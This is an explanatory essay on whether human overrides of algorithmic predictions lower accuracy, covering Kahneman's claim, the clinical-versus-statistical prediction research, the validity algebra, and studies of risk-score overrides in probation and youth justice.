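# Human override of algorithmic predictions: when discretion lowers accuracy, and why

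## Kahneman's claim and the terms needed to test it

Human override of algorithmic predictions means letting a person change or reject a statistical model's prediction about a particular case. A parole board may conclude that a prisoner is a lower risk than his risk score implies, or a sales manager may raise the software's forecast for next month. This permission is known as discretion, and organisations that grant it usually assume that someone who adds their own judgement to the model's output will do at least as well as the model alone. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 for his work on human judgement, thought this assumption mostly false.

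Kahneman made the claim most directly on 27 April 2018, in a conversation with Erik Brynjolfsson, a professor of management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), at a conference in New York on the future of work. According to Relihan's *Should algorithms be in the driver's seat?*, he said that in general "if you allow people to override algorithms you lose validity". He said people override too often, and do so because of impressions "which are biased and inaccurate and noisy".

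He did not want to send everybody home. In the edited transcript in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Capital Markets, Digital Assets, and the Disruption of Labor*, he grants that people have valuable inputs, and locates the trouble in how badly they integrate information. Algorithms are built to do the integrating, so people and machines can work together "provided the machine has the last word". He did make an exception. In AlleyWatch's account of the talk, a person may override on finding out something crucial that the machine does not know. Kahneman's example, as Relihan reports it, was a borrower with a past arrest for fraud, and he thought such cases rare. His claim is therefore about the ordinary run of overrides, and it has three premises:

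1. People override more often than they should.
2. When they override, they act on impressions, that is, on an overall intuitive sense of the case, formed without a fixed rule.
3. Those impressions are biased, inaccurate and noisy.

From these he concludes that predictions track outcomes less well after people have altered them than before.

Each premise can be true or false independently of the others, and each needs different evidence. Whether people override "too often" depends on how the changes turn out, so a manager who alters half of all forecasts is not overriding too often if the alterations mostly help. To test the second premise, a researcher has to find out whether a new fact or a feeling about the interview prompted the override. The third can be tested without an algorithm, by giving many people the same file or one person the same file twice. Even if all three premises are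 true, the conclusion does not strictly follow, because an impression can be noisy and still carry some information that the model lacks. Using that impression sparingly might then raise accuracy.

### The terms

In this debate, an algorithm is any fixed rule that turns recorded facts about a case into a prediction. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted how 3,000 Illinois prisoners would do on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in each prisoner's favour. Both that count and a large neural network are algorithms. An override is a person's decision to replace or change the algorithm's prediction or recommendation in a particular case. For example, a parole board member might see that 18 of the 21 factors are favourable but still predict failure.

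Predictive validity is how well a score or judgement tracks the outcome it is meant to predict. Researchers often express it as a correlation, such as the one between aptitude test scores and later grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For yes-or-no outcomes they tend to use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome got a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a risk score for parolees has an AUC of 0.7, a randomly chosen parolee who reoffended will have a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not 70% of the time.

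Bias is error that leans in the same direction across cases, as when a college counsellor predicts grades that are a little too high for nearly every student. Noise is unwanted variation in judgements of the same case, as when two underwriters at one insurance company price the same risk very differently. Kahneman, who had tested fifty of these underwriters, described the result in New York and illustrated both kinds of error with arrows shot at a target. Arrows that all fly above the target show bias, and arrows scattered widely show noise. An algorithm gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, so it has no noise in this sense, but it can still be heavily biased.

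A bias that is identical in every case changes neither correlation nor AUC. If the counsellor adds half a grade to everybody, the students stay in the same order and the correlation does not change. Bias lowers validity when it is uneven, either because it affects some kinds of people more than others or because it enters only the cases that somebody chose to override. A parole officer who raises one risk score in ten for no good reason ranks those prisoners above others who are riskier.

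Validity is also measured against the recorded outcome, whether or not that outcome was fair. Kahneman raised this himself in New York, when the discussion turned to hiring. If a company holds women back, a system that accurately predicts who will succeed there will give women lower scores. He thought the company was at fault, and that retraining the algorithm without changing the company would not address the problem.

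Testing Kahneman's claim requires distinguishing between overriding a prediction and overriding a recommended decision. Suppose a judge accepts that a defendant may well miss his court date but releases him out of mercy, because he is the only person looking after his sick mother. The judge has not disputed the prediction, so comparing scores with outcomes could not show that the release was a mistake. If the judge instead releases him because he seems reliable, the judge is making a rival prediction, and Kahneman's claim applies. We cannot tell which happened from a court record that shows only that the judge departed from the recommendation.

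Kahneman also saw no reason to reserve judgments about values for people. He made this case at a conference on the economics of artificial intelligence in September 2017, and his remarks were published as Kahneman (2019), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, where he calls the weighing of outcomes "the utility side of the decision function". People choose differently when they face the same options twice, so he argued that a program that had observed someone's past choices would choose better on that person's behalf. This takes the person's usual choices as the standard of a good choice. That seems reasonable for someone picking a restaurant, but much less so for a judge, whose usual leniency may be what is in dispute.

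Kahneman's most sweeping advice also comes from the 2017 remarks: "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." He based it on an old finding about noise. Researchers ask clinicians to predict an outcome for many cases, then fit a simple equation to each clinician's predictions without using the outcomes. The equation then predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does. Since it is based only on the clinician's judgements, most of its advantage presumably comes from applying the clinician's own policy the same way every time. Kahneman inferred that noise limits human performance more than bias does. Where a person can't be replaced, he wanted them to imitate an algorithm by following a regular and disciplined procedure.

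### Clinical and statistical prediction

The underlying dispute was more than sixty years old by the time of the New York conversation. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of combining facts. In the clinical method, a trained person reviews the information and reaches a conclusion in their head. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines the information, and a clerk can apply it.

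Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies that compared clinical with statistical prediction, depending on how strictly one judged relevance. In the passages reproduced by Pollock in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he reports that the formula was about equal or better in all but one. Nearly all the studies dealt with success in training or schooling, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis, and he thought it premature to state a strong general law. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that the statistics in the one exception were inflated and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

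In one of the early studies, in 1939, five counsellors at Minnesota, four of them with doctorates, predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students. They had test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form that the student had filled out, and an interview. A clerk predicted the same grades using only high school rank and an aptitude test score. Despite their additional information, the counsellors were no more accurate than the clerk. For men, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.35 with actual grades and the clerk's 0.45; for women, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.70. Meehl wrote in 1954 that the methods did not differ significantly, while Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant.

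Another study in Meehl's book is even more relevant to Kahneman's claim about inputs and integration. Skilled judges read records of first interviews and rated each case on several factors. In a new sample of 47 cases, a crude index made from their ratings correlated 0.52 with how the cases later developed. The judges' own overall predictions from the same interviews had no validity, and the judges did not agree with one another. The sample was small, but the large difference shows that the judges could recognize the relevant factors without being able to combine them into a valid prediction.

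*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest summary of this literature, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found the mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. The analysis, which Grove and Meehl had already described in 1996, covered 136 studies containing 617 comparisons and took the median difference within each study as that study's result. By their count, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 came out about equal and 8 favoured the clinician.

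The reviewers put every result on a common scale and called a study a tie, or "about equal", if the two methods differed by less than 0.1 on it. That is almost exactly the difference between a clinician who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time, or between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57. (The scale for correlations is Fisher's transformation, which turns 0.50 into 0.549 and 0.57 into 0.648.) So a tie was a small difference, whether or not it was statistically significant, and the reviewers themselves called the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. Grove and Meehl would award the ties to the formula because it is cheaper, which is a fair argument but concerns cost rather than accuracy.

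The selection of studies, by contrast, favored the clinicians. The reviewers accepted a study only if both methods had the same information or one had everything the other had and more. The clinician had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The 8 studies in which clinicians did better showed no pattern by field or profession, and clinicians' experience made little or no difference to how accurate they were relative to the formula.

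Brynjolfsson came to the conversation with a similar view of this evidence. He and Andrew McAfee, also of MIT, had published *Machine, Platform, Crowd* in 2017, and Collins (2018), in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*, quotes its argument at length. The book gives the name "standard partnership" to the usual division of labour, in which computers do the arithmetic and keep the records while people exercise judgement. Wladawsky-Berger (2017), in *Minds and Machines*, traces the arrangement to the business software and internet of the 1990s. McAfee and Brynjolfsson think it often has things backwards. They would hand many decisions to algorithms outright, and in others would turn people's judgements into numbers and feed them to the model. They do want people to check results for common sense, with a warning that many will be "too quick to override the computers",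 and they advise firms to keep score of how the overrides turn out. (They also cite the 136 studies, with percentages that work out at 63, 65 and 8, and describe the ties as showing "no significant difference", which is not how the reviewers defined them.)

Two months before the New York event, Brynjolfsson had given an example from his own profession. In *How to approach the second machine age*, Baskin reports his description of a model that used citations and publications to predict which professors should get tenure. Its list overlapped with the committees' actual choices by 70 to 75%. The professors picked only by the model went on to do higher-impact research. "If you wanted people who had great research," Brynjolfsson said, the model was the better guide. But a committee may also care about teaching or about which fields a department needs, and when it departs from the list for those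 reasons, it is making a value judgment rather than a failed prediction. The committees also weren't overriding the model, so the example doesn't show what they would have done if they had seen its list.

### The expert who sees the model

Most of the older evidence has the same gap. Kahneman's claim compares a model with an expert who has seen its prediction, and showing that the model beats an expert working without the prediction does not settle that comparison.

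In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a model is right 70 times and an expert, working alone, is right 60 times. Fifteen of the expert's correct answers fall among the 30 cases the model gets wrong. If she overrode the model in only those 15 cases, the two together would be right 85 times. If she overrode it every time she disagreed, they would be right 60 times, the same as the expert alone. The separate accuracy of the model and the expert is the same in both scenarios. The scenarios differ in how well she chooses when to override, which a study can measure only if it shows her the model's prediction.

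A few researchers did study experts who had seen the prediction. In a study by Melton, described in Meehl's book, fourteen counsellors, all graduate students, forecast the first-year grades of 543 students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. Eleven were less accurate than a two-variable equation, and the other three were more accurate, though not significantly. When counsellors knew the equation's forecast before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the equation, which suggests that their changes lowered accuracy, but the result was only of borderline significance. The study also found that the less accurate counsellors improved when they were allowed to use the equation's table, and caught up with the more accurate ones.

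Chris Snijders, a Dutch sociologist whom McAfee and Brynjolfsson quote, built a model from 5,200 purchases of computer equipment. It predicted whether deals would come in on time and on budget better than purchasing managers did. He says that experts who get help from a model generally perform somewhere between the model and experts without help. This is his summary of what he tends to see, without figures, but it agrees with Melton's result and Kahneman's claim.

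Kahneman's favourite illustration was chess. New Savanna's *Kahneman on AI, machine learning and common sense, and sunk costs* (2018) reproduces his November 2018 exchange with the economist Tyler Cowen from Conversations with Tyler's *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise*. Kahneman said that for a while after Garry Kasparov lost to a computer, a grandmaster and a program together were stronger than either alone. That is no longer so, and he applied the lesson that "the programs do not need the grandmasters" to other work. But chess is unusually favourable to the machine because both players can see the whole board, so the grandmaster has no information about the position that the program lacks. A nurse or a loan officer may have private information, meaning facts that bear on the outcome but never reached the file, and whether an override helps can depend on how often they have it.

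## How an override changes predictive validity

### Yes-or-no predictions

When a model predicts only yes or no, an override reverses the prediction, so it either corrects an error or creates one. If both kinds of error count equally, a set of overrides raises accuracy only if the model was wrong in more than half of those cases.

Suppose a model is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a manager overrides it in 150 cases that she picks at random. The model was right in about 120 of those cases and wrong in 30. Her overrides make the 120 wrong and the 30 right, so the number of correct calls falls from 800 to about 710. With the same number of overrides, she could have reached 950 by picking only wrong calls, or fallen to 650 by picking only right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar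 range for a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Someone who follows it in two-thirds of cases can be correct in anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of cases.

Whether overriding raises accuracy therefore depends on how much more likely the manager is to override a wrong call than a right one, not on how often she overrides. In the example, right calls outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so she has to be more than four times as likely to override a wrong call as a right one. The ratio has to exceed nine if the model is right 90% of the time, and nineteen if it is right 95% of the time. A manager who improves on a weak model can therefore lower the accuracy of a stronger one, even if she is just as good at spotting errors.

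In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues write that people often can't tell whether a recommendation is correct, so they override good advice and keep bad advice. In lie detection, overrides are close to random, because untrained people do about as well as chance at telling true statements from false ones. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues showed 373 people written accounts of surgery, car accidents and missed deadlines, along with verdicts from a fictitious model that was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for the rest. Participants could depart from the verdicts, but their changes either made the predictions less accurate or didn't improve them. They departed further when the model was more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. Loconte and colleagues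 also describe an earlier experiment in which a real model was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust its predictions.

Getting people to follow a model more often does not by itself make their decisions more accurate. In a pilot study by Jakubik and colleagues, 121 people decided on loan applications with the help of a model that was wrong in 4 of 12 cases. Participants who also saw the predicted profit from each option tended to follow the model more, particularly when it was wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review, applies the word "appropriate" only to people who can tell correct advice from incorrect, not to those who accept everything an accurate system recommends. That is a reasonable way to describe a user's skill, but if the model is right more often than not, a user without that skill will be most accurate by accepting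 everything.

The 50% threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. An override can remove one kind of error but may introduce the other, so it reduces expected harm when the chance that the model is wrong exceeds the harm of the new error divided by the sum of the two harms. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is healthy, and missing an illness is nine times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up. A doctor should then order the follow-up if the chance of illness is above 10%. To cancel a follow-up that the model recommends, she should be more than 90% sure that the patient is well.

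If all 150 random overrides had been of the first kind, they would have caught 30 illnesses at the price of 120 needless follow-ups. At nine to one that is a good trade, even though accuracy still drops to 710. But it mostly shows that somebody set the model's cut-off without regard to the costs. The hospital could fix that once, for every patient, by lowering the score at which the model recommends a follow-up. (The AUC would not change, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients.)

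*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2024 paper, applies the same threshold in reverse, to an algorithm that recommends reversing human decisions. Selective compliance lowers the threshold. If people are twice as likely to accept the recommendation when they would otherwise have been wrong, and both kinds of error are equally harmful, recommending a reversal does more good than harm on average when they are wrong in more than a third of cases.

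### Graded scores

Most risk scores and sales forecasts are numbers, and a person can shift a number a little without reversing it. Put the model's score and the person's impression on a common scale, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let r_S be the validity of the score, r_I the validity of the impression, and p the correlation between the two. If the person adds the impression to the score with weight w, the validity of the result is

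(r_S + w r_I) / √(1 + w² + 2wp)

The numerator grows with how well the impression predicts the outcome. The denominator is the standard deviation of the new score, which grows as the impression moves predictions, whether or not it moves them in the right direction.

When the weight on the impression is very small, validity changes at a rate of r_I − p r_S. A small weight therefore helps only if the impression contains information about the outcome that the score lacks, so that r_I exceeds p r_S, the validity the impression would have if it predicted the outcome only through what it shares with the score.

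If a score has a validity (r_S) of 0.5, an impression has a validity (r_I) of 0.2, and the correlation between them (p) is 0.3, adding the impression to the score can raise validity, because 0.2 is more than 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The best weight on the impression, relative to a weight of 1 on the score, is (r_I − p r_S) / (r_S − p r_I) = 0.05 / 0.44, or about 0.11.

| Weight on the impression | Validity of the combined score |
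|---|---|
| 0 (score alone) | 0.500 |
| 0.11 (best) | 0.503 |
| 0.24 (break-even) | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.482 |
| 1 (equal weight) | 0.434 |
| Impression alone | 0.200 |

Giving this impression its best possible weight raises predictive validity by 0.003, while weighting it equally with the score lowers validity by 0.066. Any weight above about 0.24 lowers validity, even though the impression contains information that the model lacks. A full override, shown in the bottom row of the table, discards the score and uses only the impression. The formula assumes the same weight in every case, so someone who used their impression only where it was unusually accurate could do better.

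Personnel psychologists have met the same problem when adding a second test to a hiring procedure. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (Sackett, Dahlke and colleagues, 2017) shows that if an employer adds the two scores together, a valid second predictor can bring validity below that of the first alone. It also finds that a second test's apparent value can change when candidates must pass one test before facing the next, which is roughly how a manager's veto over a shortlist works. *Understanding how and why adding valid predictors can decrease the validity* (Murphy, 2019) traces the loss to the trade-off between how valid the predictors are and how strongly they correlate with each other. In the example above, an impression would need a validity of about 0.31 to keep equal weighting from lowering validity, or about 0.21 if it were unrelated to the score.

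### What noise does to an impression

Statisticians usually measure error by squaring it, so large misses count for much more than small ones. When someone judges the same case many times, their bias is the average error and their noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. The mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. If a manager's forecasts for one product are on average 3 units too high, with a standard deviation of 4, the mean squared error is 9 + 16 = 25. Removing the bias would leave 16, while halving the noise would leave 13. Forecasts that are too high on Monday and too low on Thursday don't cancel out, because both misses add to the total.

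Squaring also makes small adjustments much safer than large ones. If the manager moves the forecast a quarter of the way towards her own, she adds a quarter of her information but only a sixteenth of her squared noise.

Noise also limits validity. Reliability is the correlation between two independent judgements of the same cases, for instance when a doctor rates the same files twice without remembering the first ratings. Validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability. If the doctor's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.49, her ratings cannot correlate at more than 0.7 with any outcome, however well she understands the patients.

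If the impression in the table had a reliability of only 0.25, removing the noise would double its validity to 0.4 and its correlation with the score to 0.6. Both sides of the test for a small weight would double too, so noise affects how much weight the impression can get before it lowers validity, but not whether a small weight raises it. Equal weighting would give a validity of 0.503 without the noise, slightly better than the score alone, compared with 0.434 with the noise.

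### The model of the judge

Kahneman's evidence of noise was that an equation fitted to a clinician's predictions is more accurate than the clinician. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used 861 psychiatric patients' scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire with 11 scales, to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear equation to each psychologist's ratings, then compared the ratings and the equation's predictions with the actual diagnoses.

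Goldberg's equations were more accurate than the psychologists they modeled in 25 of 29 cases. When he fitted each equation to a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was more accurate than the psychologist 72% of the time. But the margin was small, with an average validity of 0.31 for the equations and 0.28 for the psychologists.

Goldberg's algebra shows where the margin comes from. It splits a judge's validity into two parts:

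G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

R_e is how well the best linear equation predicts the outcome, and G is how closely the judge's equation agrees with that one. R_s is how closely the judge follows their own equation. C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained, so it reflects any valid knowledge that a linear equation misses. Replacing the judge with their equation sets R_s to 1 and removes the term containing C, leaving G × R_e. In Goldberg's data, departing from their own equations lowered the psychologists' validity by about 0.07 through the G × R_e × R_s term, but raised it by about 0.045 through the C term because some of the departures were right.

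The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings predicted better than a model of a typical psychologist. The average had a validity of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for an equation fitted to it. Averaging removes most of the noise but keeps whatever non-linear knowledge the psychologists share. It also takes a lot of work, as Goldberg noted, because every psychologist has to judge every case.

Goldberg's figures do not fully support Kahneman's inference that noise limits people more than bias does. Averaging the judgments of 29 psychologists removed nearly all the noise and raised validity by 0.07, to 0.35. A simple formula that added three MMPI scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44, which is 0.09 higher. That difference comes from errors the psychologists shared, which greater consistency would not have corrected.

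### Crude weights

If the equation is more accurate because it is consistent, the psychologist's choice of weights may hardly matter. Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tested this with data from five studies, including Goldberg's. He and Bernard Corrigan had generated 10,000 equations with random weights for each study, fixing only the direction in which each fact should count. They also gave every fact the same weight. The table shows how each method's predictions correlated with the outcome.

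| What the judges predicted | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
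| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights matched or beat the average judge in all five studies, and equal weights beat the model of the judge every time. (The 0.19 for faculty ratings comes from only 23 students.) The judges evidently knew which facts mattered and in which direction, but the weights they gave those facts were no better on the whole than random ones. Dawes concluded, as Kahneman later did, that people's weakness is combining information.

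Equal weights work well here but badly in the example of the score and the impression, even though the formula is the same. With two predictors, Dawes's expression for equal weighting is the one above with w set to 1. Equal weights are a sensible default for several facts of roughly similar value. They do badly in the example because the impression is much weaker than the score and partly repeats it. If the impression were as valid as the score, at 0.5, adding the two equally would raise validity to 0.62.

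### Later tests, and the matter of the same facts

Larger collections of studies support Goldberg's result, though the equations have a smaller advantage over experts than over beginners. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) gathered results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers; the published version (2008) counts 249 tasks. The judges had an average validity of 0.55, and the equations fitted to their judgements had an average of 0.64. These are estimates from the same cases the researchers used to fit the equations, and Karelaia and Hogarth say a real test would need new cases.

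Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at tasks resembling real decisions and left out studies in which people received feedback. The equation did better in 42 of 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the 95% interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10. In four weather-forecasting tasks the equation gained nothing at all. Organisations mostly give discretion to experienced staff, so the figure for experts is the more relevant one, and it leaves open whether noise costs them much. (After a correction for measurement error the overall gain was larger, 0.23, on a smaller set of tasks.)

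A more basic objection to using this research against overrides is that in most of these studies the expert and the equation have the same facts. Dawes included this condition when he said he knew of no study in which clinical judgement won "when both are based on the same codable input variables". If a score already makes the best possible use of a set of facts, an impression based on those facts alone has a validity of exactly p times r_S. By the combined-validity formula, that is the point at which giving the impression even a small weight stops helping. Such a study can show that people combine facts badly, but its design rules out private information, including the rare broken-leg case in which one fact outside the model is decisive.

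Some evidence suggests that people use facts the researchers missed. In the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, C averaged 0.03 when the researchers gave the judges a list of values, and 0.13 when the judges had to work out the values themselves. The equation's advantage was also smaller in the second kind of task, but it did not disappear, and extra information does not guarantee a better prediction.

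Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, studied 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and motivation, and then given an overall rating. In the three samples, the overall ratings predicted supervisors' later assessments of performance with validities of 0.17, 0.16 and 0.13. The sum of the seven ratings had validities of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.22.

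Yu and Kuncel also drew random positive weights, as Dawes had, and applied the same set to every candidate in a sample. These weights predicted better than the psychologists in 77% of the simulations for the first sample and in all of them for the other two. When Yu and Kuncel drew new weights for each candidate, average validity fell by about half, to 0.09, 0.16 and 0.12. In two of the samples, the psychologists did hardly better than these changing weights. The psychologists had met some candidates in person and may well have seen résumés and detailed test results, none of which went into the weighted sums.

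## Overrides of risk scores in prisons, probation and youth justice

Prisons, probation services and youth courts offer the most direct test of Kahneman's claim. Staff see a risk score before deciding whether to change it, and the file contains both the original and adjusted risk levels. Researchers can later compare how well each level predicted reoffending for the same people.

### How the tools work

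Federal probation officers in the United States use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA). The officer scores 15 items on subjects such as criminal history, employment and drug use, then adds the scores for a total between 0 and 18. A total of 5 or less means low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. People at higher levels get closer supervision. Most other tools for adults and young people work similarly, with different items and cut-offs.

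The officer can then move the person to another level. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, distinguish two kinds of override. Policy overrides apply to groups named in federal policy: people convicted of sex offences, people with a pattern of violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. Discretionary overrides are based on the officer's own view that the score is too high or too low, and the officer has to justify them in detail. A supervisor must approve both kinds. Kahneman's claim is about discretionary overrides. Policy overrides are closer to a fixed rule, and so to a crude algorithm applied after the first one.

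The usual argument for allowing overrides is that no list of items is complete. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, give the example of a woman who has a high score but is physically incapacitated. That would be a broken-leg case, and the designers of these tools expect such cases to be uncommon. Under the manual for the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory, a widely used Canadian tool, staff should override fewer than 10% of scores, according to *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*, by the tool's publisher, MHS. Other guidance puts the limit at 2 or 3%.

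### Validity before and after

The largest summary of this research, *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (*Psychology, Public Policy, and Law*, 2025), covers 21 studies of eight tools. In the studies that analysed overridden people separately, the AUC fell from 0.674 (95% interval 0.638 to 0.711) before the override to 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646) after it. This means the original risk levels ranked an overridden person who reoffended above one who did not about 67% of the time, counting ties as half, and the adjusted levels did so about 59% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over it.

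Among everyone assessed, the drop is much smaller, because most people keep their original level. About 11% of people in the federal data had an override. If we pair each person who reoffended with each person who did not, about four-fifths of the pairs contain no one with an override, so overrides cannot change how the two rank against each other. In only about 1% of the pairs did both people have an override.

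Another limitation of an AUC for overridden people alone is that it would stay the same if officers raised every one of them by exactly one level, whether or not anyone deserved to be raised. To find out whether the raises were right, we have to compare these people with others whose level nobody changed.

The federal study allows both comparisons. Cohen and colleagues followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment and counted new arrests, excluding those for technical violations of supervision.

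| Type of override | People | New arrest within two years | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Most of the loss of accuracy came from the policy on sex offences. Officers moved 93% of the people in this group to the high level, so the risk level barely distinguished between them. Yet 13.6% of the group had a new arrest, compared with 18.9% of the whole sample. Discretionary overrides lowered the AUC less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

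Cohen and colleagues also matched people who had a discretionary override with people who had none but were similar in PCRA scores, age, sex, race and court district. The equation they fitted to the matched groups implies what share of people at each risk level had a new arrest when their level was left unchanged. The table compares these shares with those for people who had a discretionary override, grouped by their original risk level.

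| Original level | People with a discretionary override | Matched people left at that level | Matched people left one level higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | about 7% | about 17% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | about 17% | about 27% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | about 27% | about 37% |

The officers may well have noticed something, but they gave it too much weight. The people whose level they raised had new arrests slightly more often than matched people with the same original level. Some of that gap could be due to imperfect matching, and an earlier federal study of 58,524 assessments found similar rates in the two groups. But the smallest possible raise is one whole level, which treats a person with a 7% chance of arrest like one with a 17% chance. About a quarter of the people who started at the low level went up two or three levels.

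Cohen and colleagues drew a harsher conclusion from their matched comparison. People with a discretionary override had about half the odds of a new arrest compared with matched people at the same final risk level who had no override, and the researchers concluded that the higher risk officers perceived did not show up in actual arrests. But this compares people whom officers moved up to a level with people whose scores put them there. It is good evidence that the raises were too large, but little evidence about whether the raised people were somewhat riskier than their scores implied.

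If everyone in the federal sample without an override had new arrests at these matched rates, a rough estimate is that all the overrides together lowered the overall AUC by 0.02 or 0.03, and the discretionary ones alone lowered it by less than 0.01.

### Studies of other tools

Orton and colleagues examined the records of 40,539 people in Ontario whom staff had assessed with the province's version of the Level of Service Inventory. Staff overrode the risk level in 15.4% of cases, and raised it in 94.1% of those. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original levels or the total scores did.

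Ohio's results were milder. McCafferty (2017), in *Professional Discretion and the Predictive Validity of a Juvenile Risk Assessment Instrument*, found that both the original and the adjusted levels predicted reoffending among young people, but the original levels did so better. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary, the sample was 11,008 youths, staff had overridden 7% of the levels, and the drop in validity was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the overrides were harmless, because with 93% of the levels unchanged, even quite bad overrides would hardly affect a figure for the whole sample.

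Two studies that looked more closely at the affected groups found larger losses of accuracy. *Clinical Override Use With the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory* (Schmidt, Killen and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,259 young people. The tool predicted general reoffending well overall, but no better than chance among the 10.8% whose risk level a probation officer had overridden. *Validation and examination of the Ohio Youth Assessment System* (Papp, Campbell and Miller, 2020) used data on 3,235 youths from one large county court. Before overrides, the Ohio tool worked better for young people who had committed sex offences than for the rest. After staff overrides, it no longer significantly predicted new court petitions or findings of guilt for them.

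The Static-99 is a ten-item tool for predicting sexual reoffending, and its developers advise against adjusting the result on clinical grounds. *Utilization and Implications of the Static-99 in Practice* (Storey and colleagues, 2012) examined its use with 100 men who had been through an outpatient treatment programme. Clinicians adjusted 30 of the ratings, 17 up and 13 down. On the original ratings, each step up the four risk levels went with an 87% higher rate of sexual reoffending; after the adjustments, the figure was 62%. Only 18 of the men reoffended, so the difference is very uncertain, but it was found in a group where almost half the changes were downward. A Canadian study of 3,646 people, described by Cohen and colleagues, had a similar result. Staff lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93, and validity still fell among the people whose levels were overridden.

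The one exception is *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent, Bilodeau and colleagues, 2023), which studied 597 young people at a youth centre in Quebec. Staff changed the risk level of 200 of them, raising it for 181. The AUC rose slightly after the overrides on every measure of reoffending, by between 0.005 and 0.046, but none of the increases was statistically significant. A weak score is easier to improve on, and the tool predicted poorly at this centre. Among youths whose level staff left unchanged, the AUCs were all below 0.58.

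Parent and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which clinicians and researchers separately rated 92 people convicted of sex offences on the Static-99. Their agreement was acceptable on every item except whether to override the result, for which it was only 0.15 (1 is perfect agreement). This is direct evidence that override decisions are noisy, though the sample was small.

### Why overrides run upward

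About 99% of the federal overrides raised the person's level. This is partly because almost half of the people with an override scored as low risk, so their level could only be raised. But officers also raised 98% of the moderate-risk people whose level they changed, and they lowered 33 of the roughly 22,000 people who scored as high risk.

Fear of blame probably explains much of this. If an officer leaves a man at the low level and he then kills somebody, investigators will find the officer's name in the file, but nobody can show that it was a mistake to raise a man who would never have reoffended. MHS notes that the use of overrides comes under scrutiny after violent events. It also describes a tendency to give rare catastrophes more weight than common, less serious crimes, and calls for a better understanding of how fear of personal liability affects officers.

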